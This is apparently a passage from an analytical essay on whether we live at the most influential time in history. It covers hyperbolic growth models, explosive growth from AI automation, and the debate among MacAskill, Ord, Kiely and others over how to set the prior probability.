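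For his projection, Roodman used a simpler model, in which the size of output alone determines how fast output tends to grow. He added random shocks, fitted the model to the data and ran it forward thousands of times. The median year in which output reached infinity was 2047. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the same model first produces growth of more than 30 percent a year in a median year of 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky gives the result as "2043-2065", which omits the part of that range before the median.

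The model fits the whole of history better than it fits the last two centuries. When Roodman gave it only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of its simulated histories. The industrial revolution was therefore a bigger jump than the earlier trend suggested. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

Davidson has a good explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, new ideas produced more food, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880 this loop broke in the richer countries, because people started having fewer children as they grew wealthier. Growth per person at the economic frontier has since stayed close to 2 percent a year. If AI systems could do the work of people, an economy could spend its output on more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

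This explanation makes the trend less useful as independent evidence. Davidson says nobody should trust the models that predict explosive growth unless AI can replace workers. The long history of growth can therefore make drastic effects from AI more believable, but it isn't evidence of when that AI will arrive. Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, for a combined chance of more than 10 percent. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow.

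Others think that growth never accelerated smoothly, and that history consists of separate periods of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own typical growth rate. The data can't easily settle whether they are right, because Roodman's first two estimates of output are 5,000 years apart, and the earliest is just a guess at the population multiplied by a subsistence income. He also quotes McEvedy and Jones, whose ancient population figures many scholars use, half-jokingly admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

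In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky concedes that his case would be somewhat weaker if the separate-periods view were right, but points out that this view also allows for explosive growth. In a 2000 paper, Hanson modelled history as a series of such periods and asked what would follow if the next change resembled the earlier ones. He projected a new period, probably within a century, in which the economy doubles every two weeks or faster. This projection is based on only two or three earlier changes, which is very little evidence.

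The starting date also matters a great deal. A chart that begins in 1950 shows steady growth, while one that begins in 5000 BCE shows a line turning almost vertical. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that technical knowledge of AI can't settle which period to use. In a survey that Davidson cites, the economists all thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, but the survey had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century.

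People have projected such curves before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), growth should stop following such a curve about a human lifetime before the projected infinity. Sceptics have also made poor projections. Theodore Modis, for example, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but it has passed 90 percent in the United States.

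### Growth and AI research in 2026

In 2021 Davidson wrote that economic data showed no sign of explosive growth, which was a reason to doubt that it would come within about 20 years, but that it was hard to draw conclusions about later decades. Economists still disagree about whether automation would be enough to cause explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work on bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that are hard to speed up. If a drug needs a five-year trial, a laboratory that designs drugs a thousand times faster will still wait five years. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that such tasks slow growth even when AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth could still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

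AI research might speed up before the wider economy does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out the conditions for this. Greater efficiency lets a company run more automated researchers on the same computers. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of automated researchers, and slows if the supply less than doubles. In this model, making each AI researcher more capable is not enough if their number stays fixed. Efficiency therefore plays the same role as population growth before 1880, which increased the number of human researchers.

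*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. This does not necessarily make progress faster, as an intelligence explosion would require, and the paper describes the evidence that one could happen as preliminary. But it predicts that AI will do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. If so, Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of a little over a 10 percent chance by 2036 was probably too low, though it was for AI that could automate science in general. The new evidence makes that estimate more believable but lends much less support to his two 50 percent estimates, which concern what happens after such AI arrives.

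Karnofsky now has a personal stake in the subject. In the acknowledgements to *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credits Dario Amodei as an influence and thanks his own wife, Daniela Amodei. Both Amodeis co-founded the AI company Anthropic. By August 2025 Karnofsky was working there on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). In an interview with Wiblin, he spoke of helping "maybe humanity's most important event ever go better". His connection to the company is a reason for caution about the probabilities that depend on his judgement, but readers can check the arithmetic about atoms for themselves.

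## How to set the starting probability

MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million is 100,000 times lower than Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000. When he posted *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill would have guessed that he differed from others mainly in how much weight he gave to the arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in, rather than in the prior. Ord commented that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on the prior. Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior that low, but he was "quite sure" that it was the wrong prior.

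### Ord's declining prior

MacAskill gives every century, or every person, the same chance of being the most influential. Ord thinks the chance should fall for centuries further in the future. One of his reasons is pre-emption, meaning that an early extinction or lock-in rules out any later one. Suppose each century has a 10 percent chance of a decisive event if none has happened before. The chance that the event comes in the first century is 10 percent, but it falls to 9 percent for the second and 8.1 percent for the third because the event may already have happened.

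Nobody knows the real chance per century, so Ord uses a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of getting through n centuries without the event is then 1/(n + 1), and the probability of getting through one more is 1/(n + 2). If n centuries have passed without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is therefore

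1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, a variant that gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1. With it, the answer is 1/(2n + 2), about half as large.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no decisive event has happened in that time, the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior. Ord prefers to count lives instead of centuries. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived is alive now, so he treats the next century as about a twentieth of human history. The chance is then about 5 percent by Laplace's rule or 2.5 percent with the Jeffreys prior, and he thinks the available evidence can easily raise it above 10 percent.

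Counting lives makes the prior 100 times higher, and Ord says little to defend this method. It makes sense if each life is another chance for the decisive event to happen, but Stone Age hunters could not have built a nuclear weapon or an AI, however many of them there were. Leaving them out would raise the prior further, so the prior depends heavily on what one counts.

### MacAskill's objections and Ord's replies

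MacAskill objected that the result depends on when the counting starts. If it starts with the first farms, about 100 centuries ago, Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 100. If it starts with the first mammals, roughly 200 million years ago, the rule gives 1 in 2 million. Ord replied that the start date matters much less if we count lives instead of centuries, because human populations were so small for so long. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill's even prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as an arbitrary start date.

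Karnofsky describes a similar result for AI. Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* extends Laplace's method to estimate when AI will match human abilities in general, using little more than how long and how hard people have tried. With a start date of 1956, its best guesses for the probability are 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Even with a start date 10,000 years ago, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research time and computing power ever spent on the attempt. The choice of start date therefore need not undermine the method, though these priors are for an invention rather than for a hinge of history.

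MacAskill's next objection was that the probabilities don't add up. Suppose you know that only three people will ever live. Laplace's rule gives the first person a 1/2 chance, the second a 1/3 chance if it wasn't the first, and the third a 1/4 chance if it was neither:

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

One of the three people has to be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Under Laplace's rule they add up to only 3/4, because the rule leaves a 1/4 chance that the event never happens. That is reasonable for extinction or lock-in, which may never happen, but it means the rule can't directly give the chance of being the most influential person.

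Similarly, under this rule the first person to live would have to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for a property like strength when the size of the population is known. He uses it here because extinction or lock-in can happen only once, and a century that contained either would have a decent chance of being the most influential. MacAskill doesn't think the last point follows so easily, since the people alive during a lock-in might be unable to affect it.

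MacAskill also worried, less confidently, that Laplace's rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, a lock-in of fascist values and a lock-in of any values at all. These can't all be equally likely, since the last includes the other two. Ord suggested choosing, for each event, a period in which you think it has a one-half chance of happening, and using the rule only to lower the chance as time passes without the event. This would probably work, but setting the starting probability would then require a judgement about each event, and Laplace's rule was appealing because it seemed to need no such judgement.

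Another commenter challenged Ord's prior by asking how likely it made it that the most influential century was already over. Ord answered that the probability was "quite high", since by Laplace's rule the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event is only 1 in 2,001. He conceded that this counts against the prior but didn't think it ruled it out. MacAskill added that someone unsure which prior to use should take 2,000 centuries without such an event as strong evidence for a prior that makes these events very rare. Ord accepted that this might remove much or all of the effect of giving his own prior some weight.

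That concession may have been too generous. With the Jeffreys prior, which Ord prefers, the chance of 2,000 uneventful centuries is about 1 in 80. If human history is instead divided into 20 periods with equal numbers of lives, as in his 5 percent calculation, the chance that all 20 would be uneventful rises to about 1 in 8, which is hardly low enough to justify abandoning the prior.

In the end Ord defended the weaker claim that the right prior declines over time, so MacAskill can't dismiss the hinge hypothesis on the prior alone. He admitted that this doesn't establish his own high figure either. He also thought MacAskill's method led to too strong a conclusion. If it worked, we would have to conclude that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, even after looking at the evidence.

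MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring" in a footnote to his 2022 chapter. He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence instead of building them into the prior. As a compromise, another commenter on the 2019 post averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow, giving simpler ones more weight. Assuming a big future, the commenter guessed a 2 percent chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, or about 1 in 500 per century, which is close to Karnofsky's figure.

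### An error in the average

MacAskill's 2019 prior also contained a mistake. He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. This gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, so he took 1 in a million as the natural prior, and then raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that future.

William Kiely, a commenter, argued that a prior of 1 in 100,000 must be too low. He set the past aside and asked how likely this century is to be the most influential of those that remain. If humanity dies out this century, there are no later centuries, so this one is the most influential by default. The prior therefore can't be lower than the chance of extinction this century, which Kiely thought was well above 1 in 100,000.

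MacAskill had averaged the possible lengths of the future and then divided 1 by the average. He should have divided 1 by each possible length and then averaged the results. Kiely's example has a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that there are 1,000 centuries, including this one. The two methods give

1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 1 / 900.1 ≈ 0.11 percent

(0.1 × 1/1) + (0.9 × 1/1,000) = 10.09 percent

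The correct answer is about 90 times higher. In another of Kiely's examples, humanity has a 1 percent risk of extinction in each century and lasts at most 1,000 centuries, which gives a prior of about 4.65 percent.

Mogensen, who credits Kiely, derived the general formula from the self-sampling assumption, MacAskill's own starting point. Let N be the number of people, in millions, among whom we are comparing ourselves. If we knew N, our chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't know it, we have to weight each possible value by its probability:

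prior = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

This is the expected value of 1/N, and it can be far larger than 1/E(N). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

### Should we consider only vast futures?

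In Kiely's example, 10 of the 10.09 percentage points come from the case where this century is the last. It ranks first in that case because there are no later centuries to compare it with, so a donor can't infer from its rank whether anybody can do much good in it.

MacAskill admitted that he had "messed up" the average, and he repaired his argument by restricting it to worlds with a vast future. He thought longtermists should consider only those worlds, because being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than being the most influential in a vast one. In those worlds 1/N is tiny whatever the chance of early extinction. In March 2020 he edited the post to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts for n centuries, and that the disputed claim is that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. The claim in his chapter has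 the same condition.

Kiely replied that the condition leaves out people whose choices may matter enormously. Suppose humanity soon faces a single challenge, such as handing control to a benevolent AI. If people succeed, their descendants flourish for billions of years, and if they fail, humanity soon dies out. The people who fail live in a world with a small population, but they could have made it vast, perhaps by spending on the problem instead of saving their money. Kiely's reply seems right, because extinction is most worth preventing when a vast future is possible but not guaranteed.

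Mogensen objects to the same condition, arguing that anyone who knew MacAskill's claim to be true would have no reason to prevent extinction. He suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which allows for a serious risk of dying out soon. But the prior is then E(1/N) again, and the base-rate argument no longer makes it tiny.

A commenter pointed out a related weakness in Ord's prior, which makes high influence likely only if the future is short. High influence over a long future remains very improbable. Ord answered that the size of the long futures makes up for their low probability. On his prior, a future ten times as large is about ten times less likely, so each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected population, which is therefore infinite. He warned that this result may be fragile, since a firm upper limit on the population would make the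 expected number much smaller.

Another commenter suggested comparing the expected good a donor can do in each century instead of asking which century ranks first. That comparison is closer to what a donor needs to know, because a short future that nobody can lengthen no longer counts as a reason to spend now.

### Population and pre-emption

One of Shulman's two reasons to expect a unit of resources to do more good early in history is that the population is small then, so any given sum is a larger share of the total. If settling the solar system and settling other galaxies offer similar chances of lock-in, but the later civilisation has billions of times as many people, he thinks a unit of resources can't do more good in expectation in the later period. A commenter noted that the population has to be small relative to later populations. If every generation were a tenth the size, each person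 would control ten times the share of a future with a tenth as many people.

Shulman's other reason is pre-emption. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the world enters a permanent state, through either extinction or lock-in. The chance of avoiding both for 10,000 years is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

so a decisive event in a million years' time is very unlikely. Shulman doesn't conclude that the earliest humans were the most influential. He expects the chance of lock-in to rise as technology makes it possible, and to fall later because it has probably already happened.

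MacAskill called this a really important comment and said he should have included these considerations in his post. But he argued that a small population can't make up for having no knowledge or no pivotal events to affect. If people can do no better than "a dart-throwing chimp" at improving the distant future until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live in a huge civilisation. Shulman replied that he was comparing expected values. A lottery ticket may turn out to be worth millions, but that doesn't make it the best investment. MacAskill is right if people today know nothing, but if they know even a little, donors in a civilisation a billion times larger may have to be about a billion times better at using each unit of resources to have as much influence.

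In his chapter, MacAskill leaves pre-emption out of influentialness because Trammell's model includes it in the discount rate. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* objects that this is no reason not to discuss it, and it makes no difference to a donor whether pre-emption is counted under influentialness or the discount rate.

### Is it more surprising to be influential or to be early?

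In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Shlegeris (2020) argued that MacAskill should have been suspicious of the claim that we live early in history, rather than the claim that we live at its most influential time. If humanity has a vast future, it is already astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion people. About a tenth of those people are alive now, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as living this early. Shlegeris thinks that anyone who refuses to believe in such coincidences should doubt that we are early and conclude that the future is short, that we live in a simulation, or that we are very confused.

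He also argued that the same reasoning counts against saving. If money can grow exponentially for centuries, people who can invest it early have far better opportunities than almost everyone who will ever live. Being one of those early investors should seem as fishy as living at the hinge. Shulman had made the same point in 2019, and it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the low prior as a reason to save.

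MacAskill answered in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* that people should start from the self-sampling assumption and then treat being early as evidence. A commenter named Lukas showed that this should lead to the same place. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live. The prior for being among the 10 billion most influential is 10^−90, and the prior for being among the 100 billion earliest is 10^−89. For someone who knows that they are early,

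P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10^−90 / 10^−89 = P(early | influential) / 10

The size of the future has cancelled out, so the probability depends on the share of the most influential people who live early. If that share is half, an early person has a 5 percent chance of being one of them, and if it is 1 in 100, the chance is 0.1 percent.

MacAskill called this "exactly right". He accepted that being early is "an enormous update", though smaller than Ord would suggest, because knowledge accumulates and later people may use it better. He also strongly agreed that someone unsure how influence varies over time shouldn't think it very unlikely that early people are the most influential. This greatly weakens the base-rate argument, because the prior of 1 in 100 million is for someone who has no idea when they live, which isn't true of anyone deciding whether to donate.

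MacAskill would count all conscious beings, not just humans, which would make us less early and reduce the update based on that. Another commenter thought such comparisons were a distraction, because we can assess the risks from AI without first explaining why we are humans rather than bacteria or neutrinos, which are far more numerous.

### How much evidence each prior requires

The table gives the Bayes factor needed to raise each prior to 15 percent, the lower of Karnofsky's two estimates. The three priors are for different propositions. For example, evidence that a lock-in is coming could be enough for the last row, but the first row requires evidence that someone alive today can influence it.

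| Prior | Proposition | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill) | We are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | About 18 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | This is the most important century for launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation | About 180 |
| 5 percent (Ord, counting lives) | A decisive event, such as extinction or lock-in, first happens in the next century | About 3.4 |
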